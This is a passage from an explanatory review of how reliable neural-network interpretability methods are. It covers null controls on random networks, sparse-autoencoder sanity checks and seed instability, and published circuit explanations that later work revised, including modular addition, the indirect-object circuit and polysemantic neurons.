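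The low figures are encouraging for ordinary patching, but they cover only one kind of wrong path. Liu and Chen also planted paths in which each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. On the three larger models, the range check did not reliably detect successes that used these paths, and in some settings it did worse than chance. A more elaborate version worked better on the Pythia models but still failed on one of the two Qwen tasks. The rate of patches that succeed through unusual combinations could therefore be higher than 0.8 percent in unmodified models, and no existing check can rule that out.

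## Tests on untrained networks and repeated training runs

Liu and Chen had to alter working models to learn how readily patching finds an idle path. An easier check is to run an interpretability method on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any account of what it learned is false. If the method's explanations of this network look as good as its explanations of a trained one, a good-looking explanation is not evidence of learned computation. Statisticians call this kind of check a null control, and the scrambled labels that reproduced most of Eftekharizadeh's effect were another example. Passing a null control does not show that a method's explanations are correct, because the method can respond to the learned weights and still describe them wrongly.

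### Saliency maps and a dead salmon

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made early use of the control in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a trained image classifier, with random ones, one layer at a time from the output back, and redrew its saliency maps after each step. The plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly, gave different maps once the learned weights were gone, as did GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation, which traces the same sensitivity but discards negative values on the way back to the pixels, gave almost the same maps even with no learned weights left.

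Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel's own value produced maps in which the bird in the photograph was still recognisable after the randomisation, although the signs of the values no longer agreed with the original map. The bird remained visible because a pixel with the value zero gives a product of zero whatever the network does, so the object's outline comes from the image itself. Adebayo and colleagues produced similar-looking maps with an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no network.

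"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also reports a test on networks trained to memorise randomly shuffled labels. These networks classified more than 95 percent of the training images correctly but did no better than guessing on new ones, yet some of their saliency maps still highlighted plausible parts of a handwritten digit. If a saliency map of a CT scan stays the same after the network is retrained on randomly reassigned diagnoses, the map does not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

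*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a later paper by Méloux and colleagues, takes its title from a brain scan. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis at the time found spots in its brain that appeared to respond to the emotional content. The analysis had tested each small cube of tissue separately without correcting for the number of tests. If noise passes the threshold 5 percent of the time, about 500 of 10,000 cubes will pass by chance. Méloux and colleagues got the same kind of result from BERT, a language model, after giving it random weights. They correlated its activations on 300 film-review sentences with whether each sentence was positive, and some correlations passed the uncorrected threshold.

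A standard correction removes such results. Effects that are far too large to be due to chance, but that also appear in a random network, are harder to deal with.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found such a case in SAEs, in a paper first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained a separate SAE on each layer they studied. Each SAE had 64 times as many entries as the activation had coordinates and kept only the 32 largest entries. They compared five versions of each model.

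| Version | Weights of the layers | Vectors that represent the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Random layers | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned ones | Learned |
| Random throughout | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned ones | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Before training | The model's actual starting weights | The model's actual starting values |
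| Noise control | Learned | A new random vector every time a token occurs |

In the noise control, a token such as "tasks" never has the same vector twice, so no activation can consistently stand for it.

SAEs have too many features for people to label, so Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions for 100 randomly chosen features per SAE, based on the passages that activated each feature most. The model then used each description to judge whether the feature was active on marked tokens in other passages. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

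Trained and random networks had similar scores across layers and model sizes, while the noise control scored far worse. Standard measures of reconstruction showed broadly the same pattern. A later check on Pythia-1B cast doubt on the score itself. A very small SAE, with only twice as many entries as the activations have coordinates and four entries active at a time, reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the usual SAE, but its descriptions scored about as well. The score did detect some failures, since SAEs with very little training scored much worse in the later layers.

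The networks differed in what their features responded to. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over the vocabulary with the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token i. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that is active only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0, and one that is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models it was lower and did not rise. The features there mostly responded to one token or a few, which makes them easy to describe. When a feature in a random network did respond to many tokens, its description usually scored badly. Only the trained models had features that were both spread over many tokens and well described.

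Some of the descriptions were wrong even for simple features. In a fully random network, one feature's strongest examples were all the token "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but Llama described the feature as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

Heap and colleagues narrowed their claim between versions of the paper. They first took the result to suggest that SAEs give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute, and that many features probably reflect the text and the architecture instead. In the revised version, they say that SAEs on trained models may well capture learned computation, but that a high average score for the descriptions doesn't show that they do. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, because the entropy measure distinguished trained from untrained networks when the score could not.

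Part of the reason why random networks score well is that they still process real text. Suppose a token's vector is a combination of a few directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the same few entries of z are active, and an SAE can still find them. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also saw signs that a random layer can make its outputs look sparser than its inputs. They did not determine which effect matters more.

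This makes the salmon a poor comparison for a random transformer, which carries a great deal of information about its text, unlike a dead fish shown photographs. If a random transformer has a feature that is active only on "tasks", then "the word tasks" is a correct description of that feature. A trained model also needs to represent which token it is reading, so the same feature may be real and important in one, but its existence isn't evidence that training produced it. The noise control is closer to the salmon, and the description score gave the correct result for it.

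### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. They first tested SAEs on artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 directions from a known list of 3,200 in a 100-dimensional space. When all directions were equally common, a TopK SAE, which keeps the same number of entries for every activation, recovered 99.9 percent of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although their reconstructions explained about two thirds of the variance. When some directions were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them the most common ones.

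Nobody knows the true directions in a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues handicapped the SAE and watched whether its scores fell. One version kept its random starting decoder, the matrix of feature directions, and trained only the encoder, which decides when each entry is active. Another kept its random encoder and trained the decoder and the activation thresholds. A third trained everything but had to keep each decoder direction close to its random start, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

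The table gives results for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. For the probing test, the researchers picked the one entry whose activity best separated examples of a concept from other examples, and trained a probe on it. Random guessing scores 0.50. For the editing test, they copied some entries from "Tokyo" into "Paris" and let the model continue. After a perfect edit, the model places Paris in Japan but doesn't change its answer about which language people speak there.

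| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions close to random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

When GPT-4o-mini wrote and tested descriptions, the features that stayed close to their random start scored 0.88 and the fully trained ones 0.90.

Korznikov and colleagues summarise this as random baselines matching trained SAEs, with scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. Those figures use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline does that well on both. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs did better by a statistically significant margin in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each version had only three training runs, so the remaining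 comparisons are weak evidence that the baselines are as good as the trained SAEs.

The handicapped SAEs are also less random than their description suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any random start lying within a cosine of 0.8 of a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, so these SAEs almost certainly contain no close match for it. But a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still have a learned component of length 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine with a real feature can therefore be about 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for a typical pair of random directions. A stricter limit partly answers this objection. With a required similarity of 0.95, the learned component can be at most 0.31, and the SAE still scored 0.68 for editing and 0.64 for probing.

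The probing test uses only the entries' activity, which the encoder determines, so an SAE with a random decoder has still learned everything the test measures. The random encoder is therefore the fairer control. It achieved about 60 percent of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, presumably because a few of 73,728 random patterns will match almost any concept to some extent. A score of 0.64 from a new SAE would therefore mean very little, and 0.72 means something, though less than its distance from 0.50 suggests. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs.

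### Training the same autoencoder twice

A second control is to train the SAE again on the same model, with the same method but a different random seed. The seed determines the random numbers that training starts from. If an SAE finds the features that the model uses, an SAE trained with a different seed should find the same ones.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with different random seeds on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. Each had 32,768 entries. An SAE's entries have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair entries across the two SAEs in the way that maximized total similarity, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only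 42 percent of the features were shared, and only 30 percent were shared for SAEs with 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35 percent of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

The unshared features had lower description scores on average, but some scored well. One, with a score of 0.87, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature matched to it in the other SAE pointed in an almost unrelated direction, so anyone who had trained only that SAE would have missed the country-name feature. This matters for safety work that depends on a complete list of certain features, such as all those related to deception.

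The overlap depends heavily on the set-up. Earlier studies found that more than 90 percent of features recurred, but they used smaller SAEs of the older design, which penalises the total size of the entries. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that this design is more stable than TopK. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger SAEs reduced it. The last result counts against the hope that a big enough SAE will converge on the true list of features.

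Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature recurred across runs. On average, a feature recurred in about 75 percent of the other runs. Many features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few in between. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure but does not contradict it, because these SAEs were half the size of the smaller ones in the earlier study and were trained on a different model, and features had to match only in the decoder.

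Gerasimov and colleagues removed some of the recurring, or stable, features from the SAE's reconstruction and, separately, removed four times as many unstable ones, to compensate for unstable features being active less often. Removing the unstable features barely affected the reconstruction and only modestly harmed GPT-2's predictions when the model ran on it. Removing the stable ones did much more damage. Descriptions of unstable features also mentioned fragments of words far more often, with "substring" appearing in 39 percent of them, compared with 11 percent for stable features.

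Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but each SAE divided that region into different directions. This is a partial defence of SAEs, since training does find something repeatable. But the region's effective number of dimensions is around 60 percent of the number of coordinates in the activation, so finding such a large region again is a much weaker result than finding a particular direction again. People label and steer with single directions, and for unstable features those directions depend on the random seed.

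Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features from many runs, kept the most common, and built a new SAE from them. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE, so selecting for stability seems to reduce reconstruction accuracy only slightly. But stable features don't necessarily describe the network correctly, since even an edge detector gives the same results every time without describing the network at all.

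### Larger dictionaries and basic units

Changing an SAE's size is another way to test whether it finds the model's own units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units do not break down further. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 entries, and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones.

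Adding some of the larger SAE's features to the smaller SAE improved its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Adding others made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE already had a similar feature and the stitched version counted it twice. These features worked only when they replaced the ones they resembled. Some resembled several features in the smaller SAE, which suggested that the larger SAE had merged them.

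The sparsity penalty favours merging separate features into one entry. Take a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six entries and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE can use nine entries, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with one. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, each of length one and present at strength 1. Two separate entries then have a total strength of 2. A single entry of length one that points halfway between them needs a strength of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty falls by 29 percent with no loss in reconstruction. The penalty therefore favours a "blue square" entry even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

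To look for features that merge several others, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It often broke these directions into recognisable parts. For example, a feature for Einstein became a combination of "scientist", "Germany", "famous person" and others. This decomposition is geometric and does not show how the model uses the feature. GPT-2 might use "Einstein" as one unit in some later computation even if its direction is close to a sum of others, and only intervening on the model could show whether it does. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They suggest trying SAEs of several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. This is sensible for engineering, but it means giving up the claim to have found the features the model itself uses.

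### Explanations as estimates

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues propose addressing both kinds of failure as other sciences do, by treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. It should be tested against an explicit alternative hypothesis and reported with its uncertainty.

Suppose a probe reads sentiment from a trained network with 80 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. The alternative hypothesis is that a network with random weights would do as well. To test it, a researcher randomises the weights B times, trains a new probe each time, and calculates

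p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If a researcher tries 20 random networks and three reach 80 percent, p is 4/21, or 0.19. The probe easily beats guessing, but she can't conclude that training produced the sentiment information it detects. If none reaches 80 percent, p is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. For the error bar, she repeats the measurement on resampled sentences and reports the range of accuracies.

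For an explanation such as a circuit, the equivalent of an error bar is the set of circuits that fit equally well. Suppose two internal units, A and B, both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A alone, B alone, and both together each reproduce the behaviour, so a paper that tested nothing else should report all three circuits. If the researcher then forces A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit with only B predicts 0, so it is wrong. Forcing B to 1 while X is 0 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. It is less obvious which interventions to try in a large network, and the proofs of non-uniqueness suggest that the set will often stay large.

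Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing results, with 100 random networks for each. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The third probe, which predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M, passed the test. The random versions kept the learned token vectors, which already contained a good deal of geography, but the last layers of the trained model still beat them by about 25 standard deviations.

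BERT may still have information about sentiment despite the sentiment result. Even a random network gives each word its own vector, so the average over a sentence roughly reflects which words it contained, and a probe can learn which of those words are positive. Comparing BERT with a random network tests whether training added anything to that. Shuffling the labels instead shows how much the probe can do by itself, and randomising a single block of layers shows whether that block matters. Because the choice of control affects the conclusion, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report which one they used.

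They argue that the controls take little compute, since many need no retraining. This is true for probes and patches but less true for SAEs, because each random network needs a new SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end processor to train each of their SAEs, so testing 20 random networks would take about ten days.

Some defenders of interpretability would instead test findings on new cases. This exposes chance results, because a second scan of the salmon would show activity in different cubes. But the BERT probes had already succeeded on new sentences, because these reused familiar words, just as Sutter and colleagues' test sentences reused familiar names. Unfamiliar words make a harder test. In a fully random network, "dreadful" and "awful" have unrelated vectors, so a probe trained on "awful" but not "dreadful" should fail on a sentence whose only negative word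 is "dreadful". If a probe on the trained network succeeds there, the network has learned to represent the two words similarly.

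## Published explanations that later work contradicted or revised

An explanation can pass a control on random networks and still be wrong. The best evidence of such errors comes from other researchers re-examining published results. When a later account disagrees with an earlier one, the earlier one may have been false, incomplete, or right about its own network and wrong only about others.

### Two ways to add on a clock

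In modular addition, numbers wrap round as hours do, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small one-layer transformers on this task and reported that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm. In their account, the network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. On the 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°, which add up to 420°. This is 60° past a full turn, the position of 2.

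The evidence for the circles came from the network's weights and activations, and from tests that ablated particular frequencies (how many times the numbers go round the circle). The account also helped to explain grokking, a sudden jump in accuracy on new examples long after a network has memorised its training examples, by showing that the parts that add angles were already forming before the jump.

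Adding two angles using their coordinates requires multiplication. If *a* is at angle A and *b* is at angle B, the horizontal coordinate of the summed angle is cos A cos B − sin A sin B. Attention can compute such products because it multiplies the information at one position by a weight that depends on another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention weights. Both learned the task and represented the numbers as points on circles.

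The network with constant attention averaged the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between 9 and 5 lies at 210°, halfway out from the centre. The midpoint for 1 + 1 is the position of 1, at 30°. Both pairs add up to 2 modulo 12, and both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. So does the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 2, so the network only has to identify the line.

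It can do this with absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. The midpoint of 9 and 5 has coordinates x = −0.433 and y = −0.25. Then |x| − |y| is 0.183, and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 is 0.354. A point with these two numbers as coordinates has an angle of about 63°, close to the 60° of the answer. For the midpoint of 1 + 1, both numbers are exactly twice as large, so the angle is the same. Zhong and colleagues named this algorithm Pizza, because the lines cut the circle into slices, and called the earlier one Clock.

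The two algorithms give each candidate answer *c* a different score:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between consecutive numbers, which is 30° on the 12-hour clock. The extra factor in Pizza is the midpoint's distance from the centre. This distance is 0.5 for 9 and 5, and zero for 4 and 10 because they are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is also the centre, so the midpoint alone cannot show that 4 and 10 add up to 2 while 1 and 7 add up to 8. A network using Pizza therefore needs several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that pairs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another.

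These differences can be measured by comparing how the same small change to each input's vector affects the score. The effects are equal in Pizza, where only the average of the two vectors matters, but usually differ in Clock.

| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the effects of changing each input (1 = identical) | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference, relative to the overall spread | 0.17 | 0.85 |
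| Accuracy with only the six largest components of the number vectors | 91.4% | 100% |

When Zhong and colleagues restricted the constant-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in its scores, but the Clock formula still explained about 75 percent. A researcher who had not considered an algorithm based on midpoints could have reported the 75 percent as support for Clock.

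Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention gradually and found sharp transitions between the two algorithms. Wider networks needed stronger attention before they used Clock, and some networks seemed to combine both algorithms. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers in the study passed the strict test for circles, as did at most 12 percent of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail.

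Nanda and colleagues' account was right about a network much like their own, since Zhong and colleagues found Clock in the transformer with ordinary attention. But it was wrong as a general account of how transformers learn to add, because a change to a training setting that no user would notice was enough to make it fail.

### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) have since disputed the challenge to Clock, arguing in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock, Pizza and several other accounts describe versions of one abstract algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a modular sum into smaller ones. For example, to find 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock, one can work with remainders after division by 3 and by 4. The sum leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases, and 2 is the only number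 from 0 to 11 that does the same, so the answer is 2.

A prime such as 59 cannot be split in this way, so the network approximates the split. Each neuron is active for a group of answers that are close together on a circle, and the frequency determines which answers are close together. The right answer is the one that all the groups share. McCracken and colleagues found neurons of this kind in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers.

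They also calculated how many frequencies are enough. If a network uses *m* frequencies chosen at random for addition modulo *n*, then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Nanda and colleagues used *n* = 113 and found three to eight frequencies. For that *n*, with ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 5.2, so six frequencies are enough. The requirement grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so a network needs only a few more frequencies when *n* is much larger, and counts in trained networks followed that pattern.

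The abstract algorithm covers more networks than Clock or Pizza because it does not specify whether a network multiplies or takes absolute values. For the same reason, it cannot by itself predict which pairs will fail when only one circle is left. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that constant and ordinary attention lead to the same algorithm, with geometrically equivalent representations. They reached this conclusion by comparing hundreds of circuits, treating all the neurons that share a representation as one object. Whichever description is correct, the two networks in the table respond differently to their inputs, and an explanation meant to predict the effects of interventions has to account for that.

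The circles have held up much better than the claim about how the network uses them. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven groups of researchers who found them and calls them a robust regularity, although Zhong and colleagues' figures suggest that the regularity depends on which networks people train. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that a diffusion model (an image generator) that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures also combines periodic features using trigonometric identities.

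### Shuffling cards

A group is a set of operations in which any two combine to make a third and each can be undone. Modular addition is one example, and reordering a hand of cards, where the order of the operations matters, is another. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the Clock account to groups in general. It proposed that a network represents each operation as a matrix, multiplies the matrices for *a* and *b*, and compares the product with the matrix for each candidate *c*.

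Each reordering of three cards can be written as a 3 × 3 matrix of zeros and ones. The network can compare two reorderings by applying one, undoing the other, and adding up the diagonal of the resulting matrix. This sum is the number of cards back in their original places. It is 3 if the two reorderings are the same and 1 or 0 otherwise, so the right answer has the highest score. Chughtai and colleagues found numbers from such matrices in their networks and showed that performance depended on them. Different networks used different sets of matrices, but all seemed to follow the same method.

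In 2024, Stander and colleagues published a different account after reverse-engineering networks trained under the same conditions on reorderings of five and six cards. In their networks, neurons sorted the reorderings into sets called cosets, such as all the reorderings that move the first card to second place. If *a* moves the first card to second place and *b* moves the second card to third, then *a* followed by *b* moves the first card to third. With enough facts like this, a network can identify the answer without multiplying matrices.

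Careful researchers could reach either conclusion because the two accounts differ only for values that no real input produces. The matrix for *a* has an entry that is 1 if *a* moves the first card to second place and 0 otherwise, so reading that entry is the same as testing whether *a* is in that coset. Multiplying two such entries gives the same result as checking whether both are 1. Reliably finding the matrix entries in the activations is therefore not enough to decide between the accounts. They give different results if an intervention sets two entries, p and q, to 0.5. Multiplication then gives 0.25, while a neuron that computes max(0, p + q − 1) gives 0.

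In 2025 Wilson Wu and colleagues (not the group that defended DAS) found both accounts incomplete. They tested an explanation by turning it into a mathematical proof that the network must reach a certain accuracy. Trying all 14,400 pairs of five-card reorderings would also establish the accuracy, but a correct explanation should provide a faster way. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks they trained, and checking it was three times as fast as trying every pair. They could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone.

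The failed proof rules out either earlier account as the full mechanism, but it does not make them false, since an explanation can identify the right parts without being precise enough to bound the errors. McCracken and colleagues take Stander's results to have refuted the universality claim in its original form, yet they use the same cosets as evidence for their own universal algorithm.

### How language models add

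Three groups have described in different terms how large language models add. Nikankin and colleagues found what they called a "bag of heuristics" in models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-J. Individual neurons responded to simple patterns, such as an operand within a certain range, and each raised the scores of answers that fit its pattern. On this account, the models had no general algorithm, and the combined effect of these heuristics gave the correct answer the highest score.

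Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that several of the same models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles of several periods, such as 10 and 100. The models seemed to add these numbers with a version of Clock, which uses trigonometry. Also in 2025, Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated that the sum was in the nineties, another looked up the final digit of 6 plus 9, which is 5, and together they produced 95.

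Much of the disagreement disappears when one writes down what a neuron would have to compute. Let *s* be the sum, and consider two neurons that each apply a threshold to a wave:

N₁ = max(0, cos(2π(s − 95)/100) − 0.95)

N₂ = max(0, cos(2π(s − 5)/10) − 0.9)

For sums from 1 to 100, N₁ is active only from 90 to 100, and N₂ only when the last digit is 5. Only 95 activates both. Kantamneni and Tegmark could correctly describe these neurons as waves with periods of 100 and 10, Nikankin and colleagues as two heuristics, and Anthropic as an estimate and a lookup. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites findings of both neurons that detect ranges of operands and neurons that group by the period of their waves.

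The accounts do conflict over whether the model has a procedure that works for any sum or a collection of rules that covers most sums. A collection of rules should fail on scattered sums that too few rules cover, while the errors of a general procedure with noisy angles should mostly be small or regular. Finding that ablating a heuristic neuron lowers accuracy on the sums it responds to does not distinguish the accounts, because removing N₁ would lower accuracy on sums in the nineties under either one.

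A result from 2026 favours the general procedure, at least in one model. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons in layer 18 for plain arithmetic and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) describes the mechanism as base-10 addition shared by several cyclic tasks. The model therefore apparently does not use a 12-hour clock for questions about months, though a small network trained only on such questions might. If the 28 neurons are a bag of heuristics, the set is small and applies to months, weekdays and hours as well as to ordinary sums.

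None of the three original accounts has turned out false. "No algorithm" looks too strong as a description of Llama. Nobody has shown that Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are not public, uses the same neurons or waves.

### The indirect-object circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model is the one Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 small in 2023. It completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced the answer to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that John appears twice, others use this to turn attention away from John, and a last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name into the prediction. Makelov and colleagues later used sentences of this kind to look for misleading patches.

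To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. They measured performance as the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The circuit alone kept 87 percent of this difference.

Wang and colleagues found that ablating the name movers, the heads that write the answer, reduced the margin by only about 5 percent, because other heads that had contributed little began to copy the name instead. They called these other heads backup name movers and included them in the circuit. Researchers who use ablation normally assume that the rest of the network keeps doing what it did before. That assumption failed here, so a researcher who had started by ablating the name movers would have concluded that they hardly mattered.

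Later work explained part of this recovery, so the backup heads taught researchers something about the model as well as causing a problem for the method. Some heads lower the score of a name that earlier parts of the network have already raised. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the score for "Mary" and such a head then subtracts 1. Removing the name mover also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 rather than 3. McDougall and colleagues estimated in 2023 that this suppression accounts for 39 percent of the recovery in one narrow task, and they found that other mechanisms also contribute.

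Wang and colleagues also tested whether removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model reduced performance by the same amount. The reductions differed greatly for groups of heads chosen to make the difference large, which suggested that the circuit lacked parts that matter when others fail. Wang and colleagues reported this as a gap in their understanding. Many later papers treated the circuit as the correct answer and scored new automatic methods by whether they recovered its 26 heads.

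Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that the measured faithfulness of the same circuit changes substantially with how researchers remove the rest of the model. Researchers can replace the excluded parts with zeros, averages or values from another sentence. They can remove whole heads or only the connections outside the circuit, at every word or only at some. For example, averages over sentences that share a form still tell the circuit that the sentence contains names and that a name should come next, while zeros would remove this information. The 87 percent therefore depends on the removal method as well as the circuit.

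An average can also hide large errors. If the full model's margin is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's margins are 3 and 2, both average 2.5. But the circuit reproduces 75 percent of the full model's margin on the first sentence and 200 percent on the second.

The circuit is still accurate as a description of important parts of the computation. A 2024 comparison with a circuit for recalling an object's colour gave it some outside support. According to *Artificial Unintelligence?*, 78 percent of the attention heads overlapped, and editing four shared heads repaired performance on one of the two tasks. That would be hard to do if the heads had nothing to do with the computation. The account was incomplete, as Wang and colleagues said, and "87 percent faithful" overstates the precision of the measurement.

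A similar recheck of another GPT-2 circuit had a less clear result. Hanna and colleagues had studied how the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and found neurons that favour years after the starting one and suppress those before it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* repeated the analysis with features from a separately trained replacement for the blocks of neurons, the approach behind Anthropic's account of how a model adds 36 and 59. Many features were relevant, and some unexpectedly tracked odd and even numbers. But the most influential feature for the answer "18" favoured large years whatever the starting year was, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year ended in 90.

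That feature does not compare two numbers by itself, whereas the original neurons appeared to. Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, and its replacement model gave the same next token as GPT-2 only 59 percent of the time. Neither the new method nor the old one has a known error rate, so the mismatch could come from the new method as easily as from the old account.

### The neuron for cats and cars

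The revision with the widest consequences concerns a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. This example convinced many people that neurons are the wrong thing to study, and Anthropic (2023) used it to argue for SAEs.

Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish the earlier view of neurons that respond to both cats' faces and car fronts. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and others misread these neurons. According to MIT Technology Review, as summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), he now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats' faces and car fronts share.

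In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit that appeared to spread a feature for cars across several neurons for dogs. They presented it in 2020 as evidence of superposition, on the interpretation that the network stored the car feature in the dog neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, which would make the original interpretation false. He knows of no other circuit of this kind.

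His other evidence from image models is less direct. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. When he trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100 percent were. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds, and did not combine unrelated things in one neuron. These results show that a network of that size can avoid mixing unrelated concepts in its neurons, but not that the original did, since the architecture differed. Cammarata retrained the original design, followed its hardest-to-interpret neurons through training, and reports that they spread into neighbouring concepts.

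He describes the same process in language models, where a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its inputs unrelated. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single thing.

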